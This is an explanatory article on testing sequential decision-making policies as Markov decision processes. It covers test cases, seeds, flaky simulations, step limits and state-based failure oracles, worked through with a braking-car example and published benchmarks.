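# Testing sequential decision-makers as Markov decision processes: test cases, failure oracles and their limits

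## What is a Markov decision process, and how does it describe a decision-maker?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty, in which each decision partly determines the situation for the next. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s. Economists and ecologists have since adopted it, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

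Software testers can also use MDPs. A driving program or a robot controller may make hundreds of choices in a row, and a tester needs to know where the whole sequence leads. The tester puts the system into a starting situation, lets it act until the run ends, and passes the record to an oracle, a procedure that reads it and returns pass or fail. Doing this precisely requires defining what counts as a situation, what the system can do in it, and what may happen next, and an MDP is a way to write these down.

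### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its battery is low, return to base and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot. The decisions are sequential because whether to search now depends on how searching would affect the choices available later.

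A state, s, describes the environment at one moment in enough detail that the state and the action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. S is the set of all states. For the robot, S contains two states, high battery and low battery. An action, a, is one of the things the decision-maker can do, and A is the set of all actions.

The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the present state is s and the action is a. For any given s and a, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β, so P(low | low, search) = β. With probability 1 − β it runs flat and the rescuers recharge it, so P(high | low, search) = 1 − β.

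After each step comes a reward, a single number r = R(s, a, s′). The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. (The textbook usually folds transitions and rewards into one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which also covers rewards that are themselves random.)

A policy, π, is the decision-maker reduced to a rule. π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. Many policies are deterministic, always picking the same action in the same state, and then π(s) = a is enough: search when the battery is high, say, and recharge when it is low. Put a policy into an environment and the two together produce a trajectory,

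s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, s₂, …

The states alone, in order, make up the state sequence.

The return, G, adds up the rewards of a run, often with a discount on the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts for about 39% of what it would if it came first. The choice of γ can change which behaviour scores best. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so waiting on a low battery always beats recharging if waiting brings in any cans, because recharging earns nothing on that step. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Where every run ends, γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum. Where chance plays a part, the same policy gets different returns on different runs, and the textbook's objective is the expected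 return, which is the average weighted by probability.

Papers differ in which parts they include in the definition of a Markov decision process, but in all three examples here the policy, π, is the thing under test. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, include the policy and call the other four parts (states, actions, transitions and rewards) "the environment". Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy out and add the discount factor and a set of permitted initial states. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) replaces rewards with labels, which attach to each state the statements that are true in it. A label such as "crashed" is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether a car hit something.

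Whoever models the system chooses where π ends and the environment begins. The textbook illustrates this with an exercise about driving, in which the actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about which town to drive to. Its general rule is that anything the decision-maker cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors are usually outside the policy. If a tester draws the boundary there, a worn brake is a change in P, and the policy may be behaving just as it did when the brake was new.

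### The Markov property

"Markov" stands for one assumption. Given the present state and the present action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything in the past that makes a difference to the future, such as the relevant history of a road or machine. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of planning under uncertainty, note that the property belongs to the model and not to the system it models. If the next state depends on the last k states, one can always build a larger model in which each state contains all k of them. Whether driving is Markov therefore depends on what the state includes. Describing the state more fully, however, increases the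 number of states in the model.

The assumption makes the probability of a whole run easy to write down. *Policy Validation*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, gives it as a product with one factor per step:

P(trajectory) = b(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where b(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀ and the policy is deterministic. For a tester there is a more practical benefit. If the state really does contain everything relevant, a simulator can start a run from any state at all, without replaying whatever might have led up to it.

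Readers of the testing literature will meet a shorter version of the property. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, write it without any actions, as do He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, …, s₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

This looks like a slip, since the next state plainly depends on what the decision-maker does. But testers hold the policy fixed while they test it, and a fixed policy leaves no free choices in the process. As *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* puts it, the MDP then collapses into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with set probabilities and no decisions. One gets those probabilities by averaging over the policy's actions:

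P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The shorter formula requires the policy to choose from the present state alone. Some policies also have a memory, and Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) call them stateful in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. Stateful policies are usually recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier inputs. For these policies, the formula can fail unless the state also includes the contents of the memory.

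### State and observation

So far the policy has received the whole state, but in most real systems it receives less. The policy's input is called an observation, o, and it may leave out part of the state. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a testing tool, models the observation as a function of the state and gives the hidden dynamics of a physical system as an example of what it can leave out.

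Boutilier and colleagues allow for faulty sensors too, by making observations probabilistic. Their example is an office robot that fetches the mail. When the robot checks the mailbox and there is mail in it, the sensor reports mail with probability 0.92. When the box is empty, it still reports mail with probability 0.05. If the robot checks from any other room, the sensor always reports "no mail", whatever is in the box. An MDP with incomplete or noisy observations is usually called a partially observable MDP. Its observations can range from being identical to the state to being the same in every state, in which case the policy might as well be a fixed list of actions.

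Every run therefore has two histories. The observable history contains the observations and actions so far, and a policy can use nothing else. The system trajectory contains the actual states and actions. Boutilier and colleagues define policies on the observable history and say that performance will generally be evaluated on the system trajectory. This suits testing well, because in a simulator the oracle can read facts that the policy never received.

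Testing papers often blur the distinction between state and observation. In *MDPFuzz* the state "describes the observations of the decision-making agent". Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, likewise treat states as what the agent observes at each step, and the 2023 review by Mazouni and colleagues calls the set of states the "observation space". The 2026 *Gimitest* paper, by researchers from the same Norwegian laboratory, keeps the two apart. Blurring them does no harm in many benchmarks. In Cart Pole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart, the policy ordinarily receives every position and speed that matters, so its observation is the state. In other benchmarks, an oracle that reads only what such a paper calls "states" may lack the information it needs to tell a failed run from a sound one.

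### Where the policy comes from

The definition of π does not depend on how the policy was produced. He et al. tested decision-makers trained in four ways. In supervised learning, people label the right action in many situations and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn this way in one environment. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's behaviour.

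A policy need not involve learning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, stores its policy in a large search table, and Pang and colleagues mention neural networks that researchers built to replace the table because they use less memory. *Policy Validation* describes a simpler policy. If the other aircraft is less than 50 metres above or below and less than 30 seconds away, the policy tells the pilot to climb if the pilot's own aircraft is the higher of the two, and otherwise to descend. The chapter compares this rule with a policy that an optimisation algorithm computed for the same problem, measuring how often each led to a collision in 10,000 simulated encounters. The computed policy was much safer and issued about as many warnings. The comparison is possible because both policies take the same set of states as input and choose from the same set of actions, and the simulation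 needs nothing else from them.

This makes black-box testing possible, meaning testing without access to the system's internals. The method of He and colleagues doesn't require knowledge of the decision-maker's internal logic, or of its environment's transition probabilities or reward mechanism. It does require the policy to stay the same throughout and to return an action whenever it receives a state. Several methods that Mazouni and colleagues review instead use the neural network's weights. These methods can sometimes prove that a policy is safe, but they don't work on a policy stored as a table or on a rival manufacturer's sealed product.

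### The braking car

A car drives along a line of cells towards a wall. The gap between the car and the wall is g cells, and the car's speed is v cells per step. At each step the car changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, then moves forward by the new speed. The run ends when the car stops or crashes, where a crash means that the gap has reached 0 or less. The policy under test keeps the car's speed constant while the gap is more than 2 cells, and otherwise reduces it by 1. The reward for each step is the number of cells moved minus 1, with a further 2 subtracted if the car crashes.

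| Part of the process | In the braking car |
|---|---|
| State s | the pair (g, v), with g and v at least 1 at the start |
| Action a | −1, 0 or +1 |
| Transition function P | v′ = v + a, then g′ = g − v′, with probability 1 |
| Terminal states | v = 0 (stopped) or g ≤ 0 (crashed) |
| Reward r | v′ − 1, and 2 less if g′ ≤ 0 |
| Tested policy π | a = 0 if g > 2, and a = −1 if g ≤ 2 |
| Return G | the plain sum of the rewards (γ = 1) |

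Suppose the gap is 6 and the speed is 2. The gap exceeds 2, so the policy holds the speed, a = 0. The new speed is 2 + 0 = 2, so the car moves 2 cells and the gap shrinks to 6 − 2 = 4. The car has neither stopped nor crashed, so the run continues from (4, 2). In symbols, P((4, 2) | (6, 2), 0) = 1. The reward is 2 − 1 = 1. If the car had sped up instead, it would have reached (3, 3) with a reward of 2.

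If the tested policy continues, it collects further rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and stops one cell short of the wall. Its return is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return would be 1 + 0.9 + 0 − 0.729, or about 1.17, because the −1 comes last and is discounted the most.

Nothing in this example is random, so the same start always gives the same run. Ice on the road would add randomness by changing only the transition function. If braking failed one time in ten and left the speed unchanged, braking from (4, 2) would lead to (3, 1) with probability 0.9 and to (2, 2) with probability 0.1.

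The tested policy uses g and ignores v, so it would behave identically if it observed only the gap. The state still has to include the speed, because a car with a gap of 4 that holds its speed will next have a gap of 3 if v is 1 and a gap of 2 if v is 2. The gap alone therefore does not have the Markov property. Two successive gaps do, because a car that was 6 cells from the wall and is now 4 cells away must be moving at speed 2, so the pair gives the same information as (4, 2). A policy that received only the gap could work out the car's speed this way from the second observation onwards if it remembered the previous gap, but the tested policy has no memory.

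## What happens when one test case is run?

A test case contains everything that the tester fixes before a run begins. Betten and colleagues write it as a pair,

x = (s₀, key)

where s₀ is the initial state and the key is a number that settles every random choice the simulator will make. Running the policy π from x produces a trajectory, exec(x, π). A testing criterion, TC, turns the trajectory into 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. The oracle combines the two operations:

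O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

For the braking car, s₀ is a gap and a speed. The key has no effect because nothing in the example is random. TC returns 1 if any state in the trajectory has a gap of 0 or less. Because exec and TC are separate, a tester who has saved the trajectories can apply a new criterion to them without repeating the simulation, which usually takes most of the time.

The policy must also be deterministic for each test case to have a single verdict. Betten and colleagues make it deterministic by always taking the action that the policy's network rates most likely. If the policy picks its actions at random in real use, the tester is testing a slightly different policy and will never see a failure that depends on an unlikely action.

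### Reset and step

Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, is an open-source library that gives simulated environments a common interface. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, map its two main calls onto the parts of a partially observable MDP. `reset` draws an initial state from a probability distribution and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action, draws the next state from the transition function, and returns the new observation and the reward, along with two flags that show whether the run has ended. A test uses them in this order:

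1. The tester resets the environment with a chosen seed and puts it into s₀.
2. The policy receives the observation and returns an action.
3. `step` applies the action and moves the environment to the next state.
4. A logger stores what happened.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until one of the flags is true.
6. The oracle reads the log and returns pass or fail.

The first item is difficult because `reset` on its own gives a random start, and Gross and colleagues report that most environments offer no way to request a particular one. Their tool, Gimitest, works around this by wrapping both calls so that the tester's own code runs immediately before and after each one. Some of that code changes the environment, and some checks what has happened.

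In the Lunar Lander example, the policy has to land a spacecraft on the Moon. Code that runs just after `reset` gives the craft an initial push, with horizontal and vertical components between −1,000 and 1,000, and the test fails if the craft crashes or flies out of view. Because `reset` produces an observation before this code runs, the tester has to compute the observation again if the push changes anything the policy can observe. Otherwise, the policy will base its first action on an outdated observation.

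Mistakes at this stage can spoil a whole testing campaign. When Mazouni and Gotlieb replicated MDPFuzz, a method by Pang and colleagues, they found two bugs in its code for Coop Navi, a task in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding. First, the program stored a reference to each initial state instead of a copy. Each run therefore changed the stored state, and later tests started from positions where an earlier run had ended. Second, the program never reset the environment to the slightly altered initial states that the method requires it to compute. With both bugs fixed, the program ran less than half as many tests in the same time, because tests no longer started where earlier runs had ended.

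For each step, Gimitest's logger can store the state, the action, the next state, the reward, both flags and diagnostic information. Because `step` returns an observation, a log built from its output may lack facts that the policy could not observe. The diagnostic information can fill this gap because it may include, for example, variables hidden from the observations, according to the Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for the interface.

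### One run of the braking car

Suppose the car starts 8 cells from the wall at speed 1. The policy holds its speed while the gap is more than 2 and then brakes, and this is the full record:

| Step | State (gap, speed) | Action | Next state | Reward | Terminated | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 1) | 0 | (7, 1) | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | (7, 1) | 0 | (6, 1) | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | (6, 1) | 0 | (5, 1) | 0 | no | no |
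| 4 | (5, 1) | 0 | (4, 1) | 0 | no | no |
| 5 | (4, 1) | 0 | (3, 1) | 0 | no | no |
| 6 | (3, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | no | no |
| 7 | (2, 1) | −1 | (2, 0) | −1 | yes | no |

The car stops at a gap of 2 after 7 steps, with a return of −1. The oracle checks the states, finds no gap of 0 or less, and returns 0, which means the test passes. A tester who wanted the car to stop within one cell of the wall would use a different TC, and the same record would fail.

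### How a run ends

A run can end in success, as this one did, in failure, or because it reaches the tester's step limit. Gymnasium has only two flags for these three endings. `terminated` becomes true when the environment reaches a terminal state, which may be good or bad. The Farama Foundation gives reaching a goal and moving into lava as examples. `truncated` becomes true when a condition outside the task ends the run, usually a step limit, though it can also be a robot leaving the permitted area. Neither flag records whether the run succeeded or failed. The braking car's run terminates whether the car stops or crashes, so the oracle has to check the gap to find out which happened.

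OpenAI Gym originally used a single flag, `done`, for every kind of ending. The diagnostic information included the reason, but many programmers didn't know to look there. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference between termination and truncation correctly. The mistake harms training because DQN, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and others like it estimate how much reward will follow each state. No reward follows a terminal state, but a truncated run could have continued and collected more. The single flag also causes problems in testing, because a tester whose log contains only `done` can't tell whether a car crashed on the last permitted step or was still driving safely.

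Whether a truncated run counts as a pass or a failure depends on the task. In Cart Pole, Mazouni and Gotlieb stopped each run after 400 steps, and a policy passed if it had kept the pole up until then. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, Gross and colleagues count a policy as failing if it has not reached the top after 200 steps. A deadline for reaching a goal can be part of the task itself, in which case the Farama Foundation treats it as termination and says that the state must include the time remaining. Without it, two cars in the same position could have different futures, which would violate the Markov property.

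If the step limit is too short, the oracle passes runs that would have failed later. Suppose the braking car starts at a gap of 21 and a speed of 2. It holds its speed for 10 steps, reaches a gap of 1, brakes, and hits the wall on step 11. If the tester stops every run after 10 steps, the last recorded state is (1, 2). No recorded gap is 0 or less, so the oracle returns a pass, although no action available in (1, 2) could prevent the crash.

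Policies can also learn to exploit the limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, with the time remaining as one of its inputs. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, in what they call a "photo finish". Had the simulation continued, the robot would have fallen over. They also give a small example with the same structure. In state A, the policy can stay, for no reward, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. It can't leave state B, where the reward is −1 on every later step. With a limit of T steps, the best policy stays for T − 1 steps and then jumps, for a return of 1. If the run lasted k steps longer, the return would be 1 − k.

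Raising the time limit alone may not expose such a policy, because the policy can delay the jump if it receives the new time remaining. The tester has to keep the simulation running after the time remaining given to the policy reaches zero.

Whether that is a fair test depends on what happens in real use. Towers and colleagues describe a racing car that would crash shortly after the finish line. They point out that the crash will never happen if the race ends at the line. For a delivery robot that has to keep walking, a fall just after step 300 matters as much as one just before it. Pang and colleagues make the length of the run adjustable. They use shorter runs for tasks in which the state changes quickly, and suggest longer runs for policies that are hard to make fail.

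### Why testers usually change only the start

A tester could also intervene mid-run, for example by moving another car into the policy's path at frame 50. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that changing arbitrary frames could reveal more defects, but they decided against it because it breaks the continuity between frames, so a failure found this way may be impossible on a real road.

Changing a state partway through a run can produce a trajectory that could never happen. In the braking-car run above, the state after four steps is (4, 1). Suppose the tester changes the speed to 3. The policy holds that speed, reaches a gap of 1, brakes too late and crashes. But the car was at (5, 1) one step earlier, and no action changes the speed by 2 in one step. Therefore P((4, 3) | (5, 1), a) = 0 for every action a, and the whole trajectory has probability zero. If the tester changes only the initial state,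 every later state comes from the transition function, so the run could happen as long as its initial state could.

As long as the policy has no memory, the tester can start a run from any state instead of inserting that state in the middle of a run. By the Markov property, a run that starts at (4, 3) gives the same crash without the impossible jump.

However, if the simulator's transition and observation rules never produce disturbances while the policy is acting, no choice of starting state s₀ will show how the policy responds to them. For example, a gust of wind may arrive halfway through a landing, or a sensor may give false readings for two seconds while the true state evolves normally.

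Pang and colleagues ran a driving policy 1,000 times for ten seconds each, or 100 frames, and forced the steering fully left or fully right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing one frame never led to a collision, forcing ten did in 2.3% of runs, and forcing fifty did in 11.5%. The policy evidently recovered well from brief errors in its own steering, but a disturbance at the worst moment, rather than a random one, could do much more damage. The experiment also did not disturb the other traffic or the sensors.

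Some testers intervene during the run. Gross and colleagues used Gimitest to distort the Mountain Car policy's observations after every action, and found that the distortions mostly changed its decisions near the start and while the car was building momentum. They also mention DeepCollision, which trains a second program to alter the environment while a car is driving. With either approach, somebody has to check that the changes are realistic.

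A compromise is to write the disturbance into the test case. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a benchmark of 220 short routes, each with one dangerous event such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The simulator moves the pedestrian, so nothing jumps from one frame to the next. In MDP terms, the plan for the event is part of the initial state. This approach only tests events that somebody thought of beforehand.

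### Seeds

A seed is the number from which a program computes its stream of apparently random numbers. The same seed gives the same stream, which is how the key in Betten and colleagues' definition makes a test repeatable. In Gymnasium, if the tester calls `reset` without a seed, the random number generator continues from where the last run left it, so the second run of a test may differ from the first. The Farama Foundation usually advises setting the seed only once, just after creating the environment. That suits training, which benefits from variety, but a tester who wants to repeat a particular run has to supply its seed again at the reset.

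With a fixed seed, the tester also sees only one of the possible futures. On the icy road from the earlier example, braking fails one time in ten. From (8, 1), the car crashes only if the brakes fail twice in a row, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Repeating the test with the same seed always gives the same verdict, and for 99% of seeds that verdict is a pass. Even a tester who tries 100 different seeds has a 37% chance of seeing no crash.

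The replication study of MDPFuzz shows the same trade-off in practice. To make their Lunar Lander tests repeatable, Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the simulator's seed. The seed also determines the shape of the ground, so every test used the same landscape, and only the initial push varied.

### Simulators that give different verdicts

Two of the original MDPFuzz test environments also contain randomness. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, the tester can reset the seed before each run. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, other vehicles choose a direction at random when they enter a junction, and Mazouni and Gotlieb knew of no way to control all of the simulator's randomness. When some randomness is uncontrolled, the key no longer fully determines the outcome, so O(x, π) is random and a test case has a probability of failing instead of a verdict. Software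 testers call such a test flaky.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving system. The results varied between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios. In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way junction. In some runs it got through safely, and in others it hit the other car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then hit several vehicles while trying to force its way out.

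In their later study, which used a newer version of CARLA, 96 of the 220 short routes (43.6%) were flaky. In MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were. Osikowicz and colleagues count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any safety requirement changes between runs. A scenario where the car goes through one red light in some runs and two in others is therefore flaky, even though it fails every time. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail may thus be lower than 43.6%. But collisions with other vehicles, which are what most testers care about, were among the results that varied most. A known fault in that CARLA version's collision detection may account for some of this variation.

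The later study also checked when two runs of the same scenario first differ. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, they differed within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause lies in how CARLA sets up a scenario. The runs hardly even share an initial state. Tiny differences in another car's position can then grow until that car pulls in ahead of the tested car in one run and behind it in the next. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that the differences come from rounding errors and from parallel tasks that finish in a varying order.

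The driving system can also make results vary between runs. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, studied Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In one scenario, the car collided in 4 of 20 simulations. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it about 11% of the time. In 187 of 6,158 scenarios, the collision result changed when the scenario was repeated. Apollo's path planner always gives the same output for the same input, but the timing of its inputs varies from run to run. Huai and colleagues therefore recorded the messages passing between Apollo's parts, reconstructed what the planner had received, and replayed it to the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty plans behind 658 collisions every time. The replay does not show how the rest of the system would have reacted to a different plan.

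In other systems the policy itself is random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) tested GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model generates them from random noise, so from the same starting state the robot may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next. To repeat such a run exactly, the tester would have to fix the policy's noise as well as the simulator's.

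The obvious remedy is to run each test several times and record how often it fails, but this is slow. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average, so ten repetitions of one test would take more than two hours. CARLA also doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed, which makes it harder to tell whether two runs started the same way. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in more than one simulator and prioritizing the tests on which the simulators agree, but this gives lower priority to a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

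Valle and colleagues make failures easier to repeat by shortening the run that leads to them. In their worked example, a small rover leaves its track at the 17th recorded point of its route. The tester restarts it from the 9th point and then from the 13th, and it still fails. It doesn't fail from the 15th, so the tester goes back to the 14th. The tester runs each restart several times, because a single pass or failure could be due to chance. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because unrelated randomness had less time to change the rover's course.

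## Which failures can be seen in the sequence of states?

A common kind of oracle tests each recorded state against a written condition. Let C(s) be true if the tester counts state s as a crash. A run then fails if

C(sₜ) is true for at least one t ≥ 1.

For the braking car, C is g ≤ 0. The tester doesn't have to know the right action in any state. This matters for a driving policy, because nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every possible camera image. Testers call a run that contains a forbidden state a functional fault, whatever rewards it collected. (A reward fault, by contrast, is a run whose return falls at or below a chosen threshold.)

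Published tests have used these conditions:

| Task | The test fails if | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (driving) | the car hits another vehicle or a building | Pang and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | the aircraft collides with another aircraft | Pang and colleagues |
| Coop Navi (several agents) | agents collide with each other | Pang and colleagues |
| Bipedal Walker (two-legged robot) | the robot's head touches the ground | Pang and colleagues |
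| Cart Pole (balancing) | the pole's angle exceeds 12°, or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre | Lin and colleagues |
| Humanoid (simulated walking robot) | the torso drops below a set height | Lin and colleagues |
| Lunar Lander (spacecraft) | the craft crashes into the ground or leaves the visible area | Mazouni and Gotlieb |
| Taxi (carrying passengers on a grid) | the taxi collides or takes an invalid action | Mazouni and Gotlieb |

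In Taxi, dropping off a passenger when the taxi is empty is an invalid action. It may leave every position on the grid unchanged, so the oracle needs a record of the actions as well as the states.

Studies can also use different failure conditions for the same task. In Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues count a landing outside the pad as a crash, whereas the condition in the table doesn't mention the pad. A craft that lands gently beside the pad would fail in one study and pass in the other, so their failure counts are not directly comparable.

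### Why testers check states and not odd-looking actions

Testers could instead look for strange actions, as some earlier tools for driving networks did. DeepRoad, which Mazouni and colleagues review, adds rain or snow to a picture of a road and reports an inconsistency if the network's output changes. Pang and colleagues consider this too strict for a policy that makes a series of decisions, because the policy can correct a bad decision before it causes harm. In one demonstration, their car was driving almost straight, with a steering value of 0.02, when they forced the value to 0.5, a right turn. Over the following frames, the policy brought the steering back towards zero.

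The forced-steering experiment from the previous section measured how often such recoveries fail. These are the full results:

| Share of decisions forced to an extreme | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

An oracle that failed every run containing an extreme steering command would have raised a false alarm in every run when 1% of decisions were altered. Even when half were altered, 88.5% of its alarms would have been false. The experiment used only one policy, which had won the camera-only track of a CARLA driving competition, and a weaker policy might recover less often.

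Dangerous runs can also consist entirely of ordinary-looking actions. Pang and colleagues changed only the starting situation and found 164 collisions in which the policy chose every steering command itself. In the braking car example, the unsafe actions don't look wrong unless one knows where the wall is. From (8, 2), the car's actions are 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and it stops safely, but from (9, 2) they are 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and it hits the wall.

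Measures of how smoothly a robot moves have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) studied robots whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Some runs scored well because the movements were stable, even though the robot had not done the task. Most of the measures also failed to distinguish poorly executed successes from failures.

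Checking only for crashes lets lucky runs pass. A car that swerves on an empty road gets the same verdict as one that drives straight, although the same swerve beside a lorry could be fatal. To detect near misses, a tester has to write a condition for them, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles.

### The final state, the states along the way, and their order

Many robot benchmarks check only how a run ends. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tests models on a low-cost robot, counts a trial as successful only if the object's final state meets the task's criteria without human help. Such a check is easy to write and directly measures whether the robot achieved its goal, but it does not cover anything that happened earlier in the run.

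Suppose the braking car starts from (8, 2). Its state sequence is

(8, 2), (6, 2), (4, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0).

The car stops one cell from the wall, so it passes a check of the final state. But if the road has a rule of "speed at most 1 at gap 4", the car broke that rule in the third state. The oracle has to test every state to find the violation.

The wording of the condition matters too. If the tester writes it as "g = 4 and v > 1", a car that starts from (9, 2) never triggers it, because its gap goes straight from 5 to 3. The condition "g ≤ 4 and v > 1" catches both cars.

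A final-state check can miss harm and retries that occur before a robot completes its task. In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,301 videos of real robots handling objects. The robot completed its task in 58% of them, but in 38.9% of those successes it caused some harm, such as a collision or a spill, had to retry a step, or both. The 38.9% figure is not an estimate for robots in general, because several of the 23 sources were datasets about failures and anomalies, but it does show that such successes are common enough to matter when comparing robots.

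The tester decides whether a clumsy success should fail the test. Navasardyan and colleagues score each run instead of passing or failing it. A completed task starts at 5 points and loses 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, and a further 0.5 for one or two retries or 1 for more. A robot that drops a cylinder, picks it up again and installs it gets 4. When two people compared 200 pairs of runs, their preferences matched the scores about 80% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. In another dataset, however, human evaluators often judged two successes equal even though one included a retry or minor harm.

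Some failures show only in the order of states, because no single state is forbidden. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had to store a bottle in a cabinet. It left the bottle outside, in the doorway, and the closing door pushed it in. The final state was correct, and a rule against bottles outside the cabinet would flag every run, because every run starts with the bottle outside. The robot should have put the bottle inside before the door closed.

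Valle and colleagues write such requirements with two symbols. For storing a bottle in a fridge, the requirement is

(open fridge ∥ pick up bottle) ≺ place bottle in fridge ≺ close fridge

where ∥ means that the order doesn't matter and ≺ means that the left side must come first. Each step has its own state condition. "Open fridge", for example, is complete when the simulator reports that the door is open. The oracle checks that the conditions become true in a permitted order, and if one does not, it can report which step failed.

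### How a memory variable turns history into state

A rule about order seems impossible to write as a condition C(s), because the same state can be acceptable in one run and forbidden in another. Suppose the car must test its brakes before it comes within 2 cells of the wall. Starting from (8, 1), the tested policy reaches (2, 1) without having braked, which breaks the rule. A different policy could start from (8, 2), brake once on the first step and then hold its speed. It would reach the same gap and speed, (2, 1), but it would have followed the rule.

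The solution is to add a memory variable to the state. Let b be 0 at the start and change permanently to 1 the first time the car slows down:

b₀ = 0

bₜ₊₁ = 1 if vₜ₊₁ < vₜ, and otherwise bₜ₊₁ = bₜ

The state is now (g, v, b), and the rule has become an ordinary condition on the state. The run fails if g ≤ 2 and b = 0. The first car reaches (2, 1, 0) and fails, while the second reaches (2, 1, 1) and passes. The enlarged state still has the Markov property, because the next value of b depends only on its present value and on whether the car slows down.

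Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same idea to reward a program for doing things in the right order. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and changes its memory state, u, when certain events happen. A reward that depends on history as well as the current environment state, s, can become Markovian in the pair (s, u).

In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the program has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then go to a marketplace. It receives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The program's position at the marketplace is the same either way, so the reward machine has to record which metal the program collected. A tester can turn such a machine into an oracle by making it output "fail" where it would otherwise output a reward.

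A machine with finitely many memory states cannot count without limit, so it cannot track how many times a policy has returned to a state if that number has no upper bound. This is rarely a problem in testing, because a run of at most M steps contains at most M + 1 states, and a counter that goes up to M + 1 is enough.

Checking rules about timing requires more memory. For example, checking that the car stays at speed 1 for three steps requires storing either the last few speeds or a counter. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time.

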